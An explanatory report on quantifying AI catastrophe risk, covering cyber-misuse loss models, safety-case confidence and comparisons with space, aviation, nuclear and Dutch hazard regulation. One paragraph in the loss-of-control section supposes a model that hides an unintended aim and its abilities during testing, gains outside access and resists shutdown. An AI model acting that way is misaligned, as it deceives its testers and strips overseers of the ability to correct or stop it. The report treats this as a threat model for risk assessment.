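The most detailed example here concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of attacks that AI could make easier. Each model estimates the average financial loss per year from one kind of attack.

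### From a scenario to an annual loss

A scenario specifies who attacks, whom they attack and how. The nine scenarios are invoice fraud by email, data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small companies and against large ones, sabotage of small infrastructure and of large infrastructure, such as electricity networks, and espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues dropped combinations they found unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking infrastructure, and ones where they expected AI to make little difference.

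Murray and colleagues document one scenario in full, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a web application, copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands money. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. They kept 11, leaving out those that were optional or already covered by other steps, and gave each a probability of success if the previous step succeeds. They put the chance of spreading from the first machine to others at 65 percent, and the chance of collecting the data at 90 percent. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gave a 6.4 percent chance that an attempt succeeds.

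The other inputs, with 5th and 95th percentiles as the low and high values, were as follows:

| Input | Low | Most likely | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 | counts of ransomware criminals, narrowed step by step |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | working capacity and past successes |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 | industry reports and surveys |
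| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million | a company survey |

The figure of ten groups is only one input, but it required a lot of judgment. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 ransomware operators and assumed that 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of those attack small companies, that 40 percent of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those break in through software flaws.

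The expected loss is the product of the inputs:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year.

This is the *baseline*, the loss in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI.

### Adding AI to the calculation

Murray and colleagues then estimated how each input would change if attackers had unrestricted use of AI. They measured AI's ability on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. They compared three levels: the baseline, the best AI of autumn 2025 (which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench), and an AI that reliably solves every problem in both. The best AI systems are now well above the middle level.

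No data connect a score on these tests with the number of criminal groups or the damage they do. Murray and colleagues therefore used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of turning experts' judgments into numbers. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. After a discussion led by superforecasters, the experts estimated everything again.

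Each expert had to give 50 such sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five fictional experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

A computer combines the estimates by *Monte Carlo simulation*. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions (100,000 for the ransomware scenario), the results form a distribution. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be simpler but misleading. Experts tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and the average can be much higher than that when a range has a long upper tail.

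As with an AI agent's milestones, multiplying the steps' probabilities can understate the risk if a hidden cause, such as the attackers' skill, affects several steps at once. Murray and colleagues capture part of this effect by tying several steps to the same test and by drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, most risk models don't attempt even that. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related, and builders usually assume that none are.

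### What the nine risk models found

With the AI of autumn 2025, the expected loss rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud, and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. For those two, the simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. An auditor who saw only the totals might conclude that AI makes espionage less harmful, even though part of the fall came from how the simulated experts described their uncertainty.

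Murray and colleagues found that none of the four kinds of input (attackers, attempts, success and damage) was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios. They also calculated how much the distribution of losses would change if one of these were known exactly. The change was similar for all four, so an auditor can't determine the total by investigating only one.

They report that the distributions of losses spread out in nearly every scenario as AI became more capable. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave these annual losses:

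| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |
| Solves every test problem | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion | 96 |

The range grew by about two thirds in dollars but shrank by half as a ratio of its high end to its low end, because the low end rose proportionally more. The human experts' distributions had longer upper tails as capability increased, while the simulated experts' showed no clear pattern. By either measure, the range is far too wide to tell whether a loss is just above or just below a limit.

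The human and simulated experts both assessed this scenario, so their answers give some idea of how much two teams' estimates of the same risk might differ. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower numbers for attackers, attempts and damage, by up to 70 percent. These gaps multiply, so if one panel's figures for all three were 70 percent lower, its total would be about 37 times lower. The panels' actual estimates of how much AI would increase losses differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Both panels used the same scenario, baseline and formula, so two teams that chose their own could easily differ by more.

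Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers partly to show experts where they disagree.

### Bands and networks

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues dealt with the uncertainty differently, by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through a classification of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few chosen scenarios. They trace paths from these features to harm, and backwards from harm to the features that would make it possible. They then give a band of risk for each category and write down their assumptions.

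When the evidence is weak, a band reflects the uncertainty better than a precise figure, and the systematic search makes it harder to overlook a danger. But as with any range, an auditor can't tell whether the model complies if the legal limit falls inside the band. Moving the edge of the band to the limit would avoid this problem, but assessors would then disagree about which side of the edge the model belongs on.

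Earlier in 2026, Jackson and some of the same colleagues proposed using a *Bayesian network* to judge whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of causes. Murray and colleagues also used one, but only to represent a chain of attack steps. The newer proposal includes defenders' measures as causes too. A table for the success of an attack might look like this (the figures are invented):

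| | Target has fixed the flaw | Target has not |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write the attack code | 5% | 40% |
| AI cannot | 1% | 10% |

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI can write the code and, independently, a 60 percent chance that the target has fixed the flaw. The attack then has about a 12 percent chance of success. If a test shows that the AI can write the code, the figure rises to 19 percent. Two auditors who disagree can find the entry responsible, which is better than arguing about the total.

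But the tables grow quickly. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, and experts have to supply most of them where data are scarce. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

### How doubts add up in a safety case

A developer could instead try to show how much confidence its safety case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to attach a probability to the claim that deploying an AI model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It works through one small part of the argument, which says that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring would have to detect every such attack within one day, the developer would have to update the safety case within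 the next five days, and the shutdown could take at most one more day.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent. Four supporting assumptions brought the number of components to seven. They combined the components in two ways. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, which gave 20 percent confidence in the seven-day claim. The more cautious method allows for any relationship between the doubts and simply adds them up:

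confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇),

where each d is the probability that one component is false. Here the doubts added up to more than 1, so the method guaranteed no confidence at all.

For 95 percent confidence in the seven-day claim, each component would need a probability p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, or p ≈ 99.3 percent.

A full safety case has many more components. With 100, each would need about 99.95 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3 percent to be extremely difficult to reach, especially for claims about the future, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. A more thorough case can also score lower, because each added claim that is at all uncertain reduces the overall figure. Separate arguments for the same claim could raise that figure if they don't share a weakness.

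They also tested a way to make the component estimates repeatable. Fifty simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely various objections to the safety case were to hold. They put the probability that the objection about developers having a motive to avoid shutdowns holds at 67 percent, and this estimate varied by only about 6 percentage points over ten runs. A second auditor could therefore reproduce the figure. But copies of one AI model can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

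Even a reliable confidence figure would differ from the probability of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster, which is separate from the forecast chance of rain. Twenty percent confidence in the seven-day claim doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of disaster, because the shutdown might take eight days or no dangerous attack might ever occur. The risk can also be too high when confidence is high. Ord and colleagues showed that even a small chance that the argument is wrong can contribute more risk than the limit allows.

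A developer could include the probability in the claim itself, for example by claiming that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated number of deaths is below a stated percentage. The developer would then need a risk model to support the claim.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can already check a good deal of the ransomware calculation. The arithmetic is easy to repeat, and anyone can see what happens if an input changes. With one criminal group instead of ten, the baseline loss falls to about $10 million, and with 40 it rises to about $410 million. The inputs are also open to inspection. From past cases, Murray and colleagues inferred that a ten-person group completes about 35 successful attacks a year. The inputs they finally chose imply only

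200 × 0.064 ≈ 13.

They chose the lower figure because they gave more weight to how many attacks a group has time to attempt. But an auditor could ask them to defend that choice, because the higher figure would nearly triple the estimated loss.

They also compared part of the result with an outside figure. Their estimate, scaled up to all ransomware criminals, implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, while recorded payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024. That is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the loss per attack in the risk model, and the scaling assumes that all the criminals earn about the same.

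An auditor must also check which event a probability describes, because the same system can seem low-risk per interaction and high-risk over a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes this point about the EU's law.

The standard way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with floods. Jackson and colleagues, who include builders of all three designs, point out that this is impossible for catastrophes that have not occurred. Even for ordinary cybercrime, sources report losses in very different ways. It is also becoming harder to estimate how much cybercrime would occur without AI, because attackers increasingly use it and incident records rarely show how much it helped.

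They suggest validating parts of a risk model instead. In an *uplift study*, for instance, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of novices without it. An auditor could then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. But researchers can't run such a study on a state's best hackers, and it measures only existing AI.

None of this shows that the scenarios cover enough of the risk. Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios from a much larger number, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. Participants at the workshop thought that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk, whereas a safety limit calls for an upper bound. A lower bound can show that a developer has failed, if well-supported scenarios already add up to more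 than the limit, but it cannot show that the developer has passed. Even a finding of failure requires care, because Murray and colleagues leave out the AI developer's safeguards and most of the ways defenders might adapt, and both omissions raise the estimate.

The final probability is further out of reach, because the cyber risk models calculate average losses in dollars, not the chance of a catastrophe. The baseline ransomware inputs imply 128 successful attacks a year. Suppose a fraction q of such attacks would each kill more than 50 people, perhaps by disabling medical equipment. The chance of at least one such attack in a year is then about 128 × q, and keeping it below one in a million requires

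q < 10⁻⁶ / 128 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹.

Existing records of attacks are far too short to confirm this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses are hard to estimate by intuition, and they recommend modelling these losses separately.

Comparisons between safeguards are easier to defend than estimates of annual loss. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different annual losses and still both show that one safeguard reduces the loss more than another. A regulator could reasonably use that shared result to decide what to require first, provided it doesn't come from a mistaken assumption built into both models.

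### Misuse and loss of control

The ransomware calculation could draw on counts of gangs, surveys of victims, court cases and an agreed catalogue of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons or loss of control, and they consider loss of control especially hard to map because it has no historical precedent.

Suppose an AI model acquires an aim that its developer did not intend, hides it during testing, gains access to outside computers and keeps running despite attempts to stop it. Testers can measure whether the model is able to gain that access, but they have no baseline rate for how often training produces such an aim. The steps are also closely connected, since a model that conceals its aims may also conceal its abilities, which would make the measured step look safer than it is. Simulated experts are a particularly doubtful substitute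 for data here. Jackson and colleagues warn that they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and that more capable ones might give biased answers.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers step-by-step probability models but chooses two other methods. In one, analysts map who is supposed to control what and ask how each control could fail or make things worse. In the other, they look for ways ordinary variations in people's work could combine to create a danger without any single failure. Such an analysis might show, for example, that nobody on the night shift has authority to shut down a misbehaving AI agent. An inspector could check whether the developer has since given someone that authority, but could not calculate how much the change lowered the probability of catastrophe.

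## How have other regulators decided whether such limits were met?

Regulators in other fields have long judged whether an operator meets a numerical limit on a rare disaster. The closest parallel to a limit on one AI deployment comes from space exploration, where the limit applies to a single mission and nobody may ever find out whether the mission caused the harm.

### One microbe in a distant ocean

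Europa, a moon of Jupiter, probably has an ocean beneath its ice. If a spacecraft carried bacteria there, later missions might mistake them for native life. NASA therefore requires the probability that a mission contaminates such an ocean to be below 1 in 10,000. Contamination means that a single living microbe from Earth reaches liquid water, and for Europa the limit covers the period up to the year 3000. Nobody could search an ocean under kilometres of ice for one microbe, so NASA has to rely on a calculation made before launch.

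The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), the international scientific body that maintains these rules, adopted the 10⁻⁴ figure in 1964 for spacecraft that land on planets. The National Academies note that the historical literature doesn't record why COSPAR chose it.

Mission planners traditionally calculated the probability with a formula from the physicist Sidney Coleman and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It starts with the number of microbes on the spacecraft, N₀, and multiplies it by a series of factors:

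N = N₀ × F₁ × F₂ × … × F₇.

A study of Europa published in 2000 calculated N, the expected number of microbes that end up growing in Europa's ocean. The factors included the fraction of microbes that survive cleaning, the cruise through space and Jupiter's radiation, and the chance of landing where the ice is active. According to the National Academies, when N is far below one, it equals the probability that at least one microbe grows there. The study's worked example gave an N of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit.

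In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against multiplying the factors in this way because they were neither independent nor well known. Suppose one microbe in 1,000 survives the cruise and one in 1,000 survives Jupiter's radiation. Multiplying gives one in a million, but if the same hardy microbes survive both, the true figure is one in 1,000. Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic, because all the microbes travel on one spacecraft. If 10,000 of them would survive and the spacecraft has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in an active area, the formula gives the expected number of microbes, 0.01, although the probability of contamination is only one in a million.

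The committee thought that, of the factors, only the chance of landing at an active site might be known to within a few orders of magnitude. Biologists have grown fewer than 1 percent of the kinds of single-celled organism found in nature, so planners can't reliably count even the microbes present at launch. The committee recommended against multiplying such factors unless data clearly establish each one's value, variation and independence.

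It proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. Planners would ask, for example, whether current data indicate that the destination lacks liquid water, or lacks an element that life on Earth needs. A yes to any of the first six questions would free the mission from strict measures. The seventh question is whether five hours at 60°C would kill everything that could grow there. If so, that treatment would be enough. If every answer is no, planners would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours, or they might have to cancel the mission.

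These questions avoid multiplying doubtful numbers, but the fifth still involves a probability. It is whether the spacecraft has less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years. The committee thus kept the limit for the part of the problem that scientists could estimate best.

COSPAR did not adopt the questions for these moons. Its policy still required a calculated probability below 10⁻⁴, with "a conservative estimate of poorly known parameters" (Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues, 2019, *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*).

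### How Europa Clipper passed

NASA launched Europa Clipper in October 2024 to fly past Europa dozens of times. The spacecraft is not supposed to touch the moon, but a breakdown could leave it on a collision course. For each manoeuvre, the team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) therefore calculated

P(impact) × P(resurfacing | impact) × P(survival | impact and resurfacing),

and added up the results. Resurfacing means that geological activity renews the ice where the debris lies, which the team cautiously treated as contact with liquid water. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

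The team inferred the rate of resurfacing from the age of Europa's surface, which scientists estimate from its craters. If the surface is on average 20 million years old, a given square kilometre has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of renewal within 1,000 years. The results were as follows:

| | Best case | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft hits Europa | 0.42% | 1.25% | 2.43% |
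| Ice under the debris renews in time | 0.0066% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| A microbe survives | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| Contamination | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The best estimate is less than a quarter of the limit, while the worst case is eight times the limit. NASA accepted the best estimate as showing compliance. The phrase "conservative estimate" doesn't specify which of the two figures to use, and a stricter assessor could have used the same table to find that the mission exceeded the limit.

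In November 2018 the team presented an earlier figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which was above the limit, to a workshop of outside experts. On the last day of the workshop, with the experts' advice, the team changed three inputs: how widely debris would spread, the angle at which wreckage would ricochet, and the radiation dose that counts as sterilising. The new figure was below the limit. JPL and NASA headquarters then signed a memorandum that recorded the agreed model and inputs.

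The inputs changed after the first answer came out too high, but the outside experts, who included microbiologists, geologists and statisticians, thought that several of the original inputs were too cautious. They also rejected a lower figure that JPL's engineers proposed for how many microbes settle on the spacecraft after cleaning, and told them to keep the official figure until peer-reviewed data supported a new one. These judgments make the changes look less like the wishful reasoning that critics expect from AI companies. The memorandum also made the result checkable by fixing the model and inputs.

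Whether the spacecraft met the limit also depended on how the harm was defined. Planners chose a period of about 1,000 years because 100 seemed too short for missions that take decades, and they saw no solid justification for 10,000. A period of 10,000 years would have raised the best estimate roughly tenfold, to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which would have put the same spacecraft over the limit.

The calculation also helped with the design. DiNicola (2026) concludes in *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, a JPL presentation, that large-scale sterilisation would not have significantly reduced Clipper's risk. The team could therefore avoid heat treatments that might have damaged the electronics.

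DiNicola also recalculated the probability that NASA's two Viking missions of 1975 would contaminate Mars. The result was 1.11 × 10⁻⁴, within the combined allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The project's own estimate was close, at 1.02 × 10⁻⁴, because both calculations used nearly all the same inputs, including a one-in-a-million chance that a surviving spore would grow on Mars. If that chance were one in 10,000, the total would be more than ten times the allowance.

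After Viking, planners replaced the probability limit for Mars with limits on spore counts, as Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues describe. An inspector can swab a spacecraft and count the spores that grow, much as a tester can measure an AI model's capabilities. JPL is now developing probability models for Mars again, partly because commercial and human missions may need other ways to show that they comply.

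### One in a billion per flight hour

Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each *failure condition* of an aircraft's systems, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators derived it from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

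10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

An observed accident rate thus became a design target. The target doesn't cover the other nine tenths of accidents, whose causes include weather and pilot error.

Engineers can often show that hardware meets the target by combining failure rates they can test. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure.

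Regulators can approve aircraft software without anyone estimating how often it will fail. Under DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, a program whose failure could be catastrophic must instead go through the most demanding development process. Its makers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and other people verify much of the work.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators first demand an extremely low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that it has been met, accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". Following good practice is a sensible way to build software, but they found little hard evidence of how much it improves the result. Even engineers who use IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, did not agree on how much reliability its recommended practices achieve.

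Some defenders of DO-178 used Littlewood and Strigini's own work to argue that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini answered that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think their preferred set makes accidents less likely, which is a claim about probability. This seems right, but it still leaves a regulator without a figure for that probability.

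The safety record is a better defence. Airliners have flown hundreds of millions of hours with software approved in this way, and investigators have traced very few fatal crashes to it. This is good evidence that the whole aviation system works, including pilots who can often recover from a fault, but weaker evidence that the software meets the numerical limit. Even 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, at 95 percent confidence, and that bound is 30 times the limit.

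The process also depends on having the right requirements. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its designers had specified, so checking the code against the specification could not have revealed that the specification was dangerous.

Developers can't even carry out the main check on a frontier model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers "grow" such models by fitting them to data and have no complete blueprint of their internal logic. Engineers therefore can't trace the requirement "don't help anyone build a weapon" to the part of the model that implements it.

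### Nuclear goals and bands

The numbers in US nuclear regulation are less binding than they look. The regulator's instructions from 1990 contradict the claim in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) that American operators must demonstrate a risk of core damage below 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

Under the safety goals that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986, people near a nuclear plant should bear no significant additional risk, and the risk to society should be "comparable to or less than" that of other viable ways to generate electricity. The NRC quantified these goals by comparing the risks with everyday dangers. For example, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living near a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents.

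*SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum from the commission's secretary to its staff, says the goals are for general use, "not to make specific licensing decisions". It calls a core damage probability of 10⁻⁴ a year "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations on accident prevention, but says risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Plants had to provide "adequate protection". The commission judged this case by case, and normally presumed it if a plant followed the regulations. The commission therefore used the numbers to help decide whether its regulations were strict enough, and required plants to follow those regulations.

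This is now changing for some new reactors. Under an optional licensing route called Part 53, applicants must meet a fixed limit on the radiation dose at the edge of the site in certain prescribed accidents. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that for other accidents, applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" to show an appropriate level of safety. Applicants propose these metrics and their targets themselves, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026).

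NRC staff had earlier proposed writing the numerical health objectives into the rule. The Breakthrough Institute (2022), a think tank, objected that a performance metric must be measurable or calculable and that the health objectives were neither. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) called for metrics that applicants can use and the NRC can review. In August 2026 the NRC published its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on acceptable ways to develop such metrics. The regulator is still working out how to apply these numbers to a single plant, even though the industry has decades of experience with risk assessment.

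Britain's guideline is that an annual risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The law requires this reduction, and inspectors use the numbers to decide how strongly to press operators for it. Behrens and Özcan note that operators submit safety cases and that the regulator judges each facility individually.

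A wide middle band makes disagreement between assessors matter less. If one assessor puts a plant's risk at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and another at 3 × 10⁻⁵, both place it in the middle band and then ask which improvements are worth their cost. But the band spans only a factor of 100, so an assessor who puts the risk of an AI release somewhere between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻² could not say which of the three bands the release belongs in.

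The duty to make reasonable improvements would still apply. It is probably the most useful part of the British approach for AI, because a regulator does not need to know the total risk to ask whether a developer has left out a cheap and effective safeguard.

### Dutch limits with a prescribed calculation

The Netherlands has a binding limit, which inspectors can check, on the risk from sites that handle dangerous substances, such as chemical plants and gas depots. For a person who stays unprotected at any nearby home or school all year, the probability of being killed by an accident at the site must be no higher than one in a million per year. The government put this limit into a national decree in 2004, four years after an explosion at a fireworks depot in Enschede killed 23 people. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, authorities may depart from the figure if they give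 good reasons.

Engineers would disagree about the probability if they could choose their own methods. In a European project around 2000, seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage facility, and their estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed widely, though the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. Dutch law deals with this by prescribing how to calculate the risk. The rule for the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico does too, but Dutch law also fixes many of the inputs. Assessors must use the software package Safeti-NL and an official manual.

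The manual gives standard failure frequencies. For a pressurised storage tank, Dutch assessors have long used 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for a sudden release of the whole contents and the same figure for a release that takes ten minutes. At a house where either release would certainly kill, and where nothing else adds to the risk, the result is

5 × 10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶ per year,

which is exactly the limit. A second tank of the same kind would put the house over it. The prescribed procedure makes the limit both well defined and checkable.

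The calculated risk may still be wrong for a particular site. The calculation uses the same standard failure frequency for a badly maintained tank as for a well-maintained one, so inspectors have to enforce maintenance under other rules. If the government doubled that frequency, the calculated risk at some houses would exceed the limit even though no tank had become more dangerous. The calculated risk is a convention for deciding where people may build, supported by data on how similar equipment fails.

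The binding limit also concerns the risk to one person at one place. For accidents that kill many people at once, the Netherlands long used a benchmark of one in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths and one in 10 million a year for 100 or more. Authorities could allow a higher risk if they justified the decision. A binding limit on AI catastrophe would thus be strict about a kind of event for which even Dutch law allowed exceptions.

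### Would the same methods work for AI?

The numbers in these fields have different origins and uses:

| Field | Number | What it is | How the regulator uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa Clipper | 10⁻⁴ per mission | limit on a calculated probability | accepts the mission if the agreed model gives a lower figure |
| Aircraft systems | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | design target derived from past accidents | requires analysis for hardware and an approved process for software |
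| US reactors, 1990 | 10⁻⁴ core damage per year | benchmark | tests whether the regulations are strict enough |
| British reactors | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year | boundaries between bands | decides how hard to press for improvements |
| Dutch hazardous sites | 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year | limit on the output of a prescribed calculation | keeps homes and dangerous sites apart |

All of these regulators decide without waiting to count disasters. The Dutch and Clipper cases are the closest to a binding probability limit, and both depend on an authority that settled the disputed inputs. An AI regulator could do the same by publishing a table that converts a model's score on a hacking test and the strength of its safeguards into an official probability of catastrophe, so that two assessors would reach the same verdict.

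But the entries in that table would have much weaker support. Dutch engineers can draw on the histories of many similar tanks, and the Clipper team could use orbital mechanics and crater counts. Most of the AI entries would be expert guesses. Developers could also train their models to do well on the prescribed tests without making them safer, which is not a problem with storage tanks.

Most of these calculations also leave out attackers, but reactor regulators had to consider them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that in 1980 the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety thought it would be hard to show that the frequency of large-scale fuel melting was much below 10⁻⁴ a year, partly because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. For an AI model that could help attackers, deliberate misuse may be the main source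 of risk.

The older technologies also changed slowly enough for regulators to finish their work. The Clipper team agreed on its model and inputs years before launch, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so an official table might be out of date before the regulator finished consulting on it.

### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

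Touzet and colleagues reviewed risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed, or *deterministic*, requirements. For example, a reactor must withstand the sudden loss of its coolant even if the worst single failure of a safety system occurs at the same time. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. The operator can pass or fail such requirements without anyone estimating how likely the event is.

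Fixed requirements cover only the accidents that someone has chosen to include. Touzet and colleagues note that traditional analysis had struggled to predict the combination of equipment failures and human errors in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. Probabilistic methods were better at finding such combinations because analysts used them to search thousands of possible sequences of events. But fixed requirements give some protection if the estimated probabilities are wrong.

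Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to use both. They sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit that modelling, and regulators compare the results with a risk level set in advance. They admit that strong fixed guarantees are difficult because current AI models are opaque, and they call for research into provably safe AI systems.

Regulators could impose some fixed requirements before that research is done. They could require a developer to be able to detect an attack and cut off the attacker's access even if the model's filters fail completely. They could also require that no single employee be able to copy the model's weights. Inspectors could test either requirement directly. Meeting these requirements would remove some ways for a single failure to lead to disaster, though it would not show that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a million.

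### Nuclear power was new once too

Supporters of a probability limit can point out that nuclear power was also a young technology when people first proposed numerical safety limits for it, as the NRC history confirms. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a criterion that linked the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. That was eight years before anyone published a method for quantifying the safety of the most common type of reactor. In 1973 US regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

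This history is a good reason to think it is not too early to discuss a number for AI. But regulators did not use the early nuclear numbers to decide who got a licence. When the advisory committee recommended quantitative goals in 1979, it expected engineering judgment to remain the main or only basis for many decisions and described the goals as yardsticks for that judgment. In 1990, 23 years after Farmer's proposal and with thousands of reactor-years of experience worldwide, the commission still thought the estimates too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same role for AI risk thresholds today.

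AI regulators may not have as long to learn. Behrens and Özcan observe that several dangerous industries got risk thresholds only after an accident had harmed the public. The United States, for instance, passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. A limit meant to prevent the first AI catastrophe has to be set without data from one. Regulators therefore have a reason to act before the estimates are good, and they can do so by setting fixed requirements, without first agreeing on a probability.
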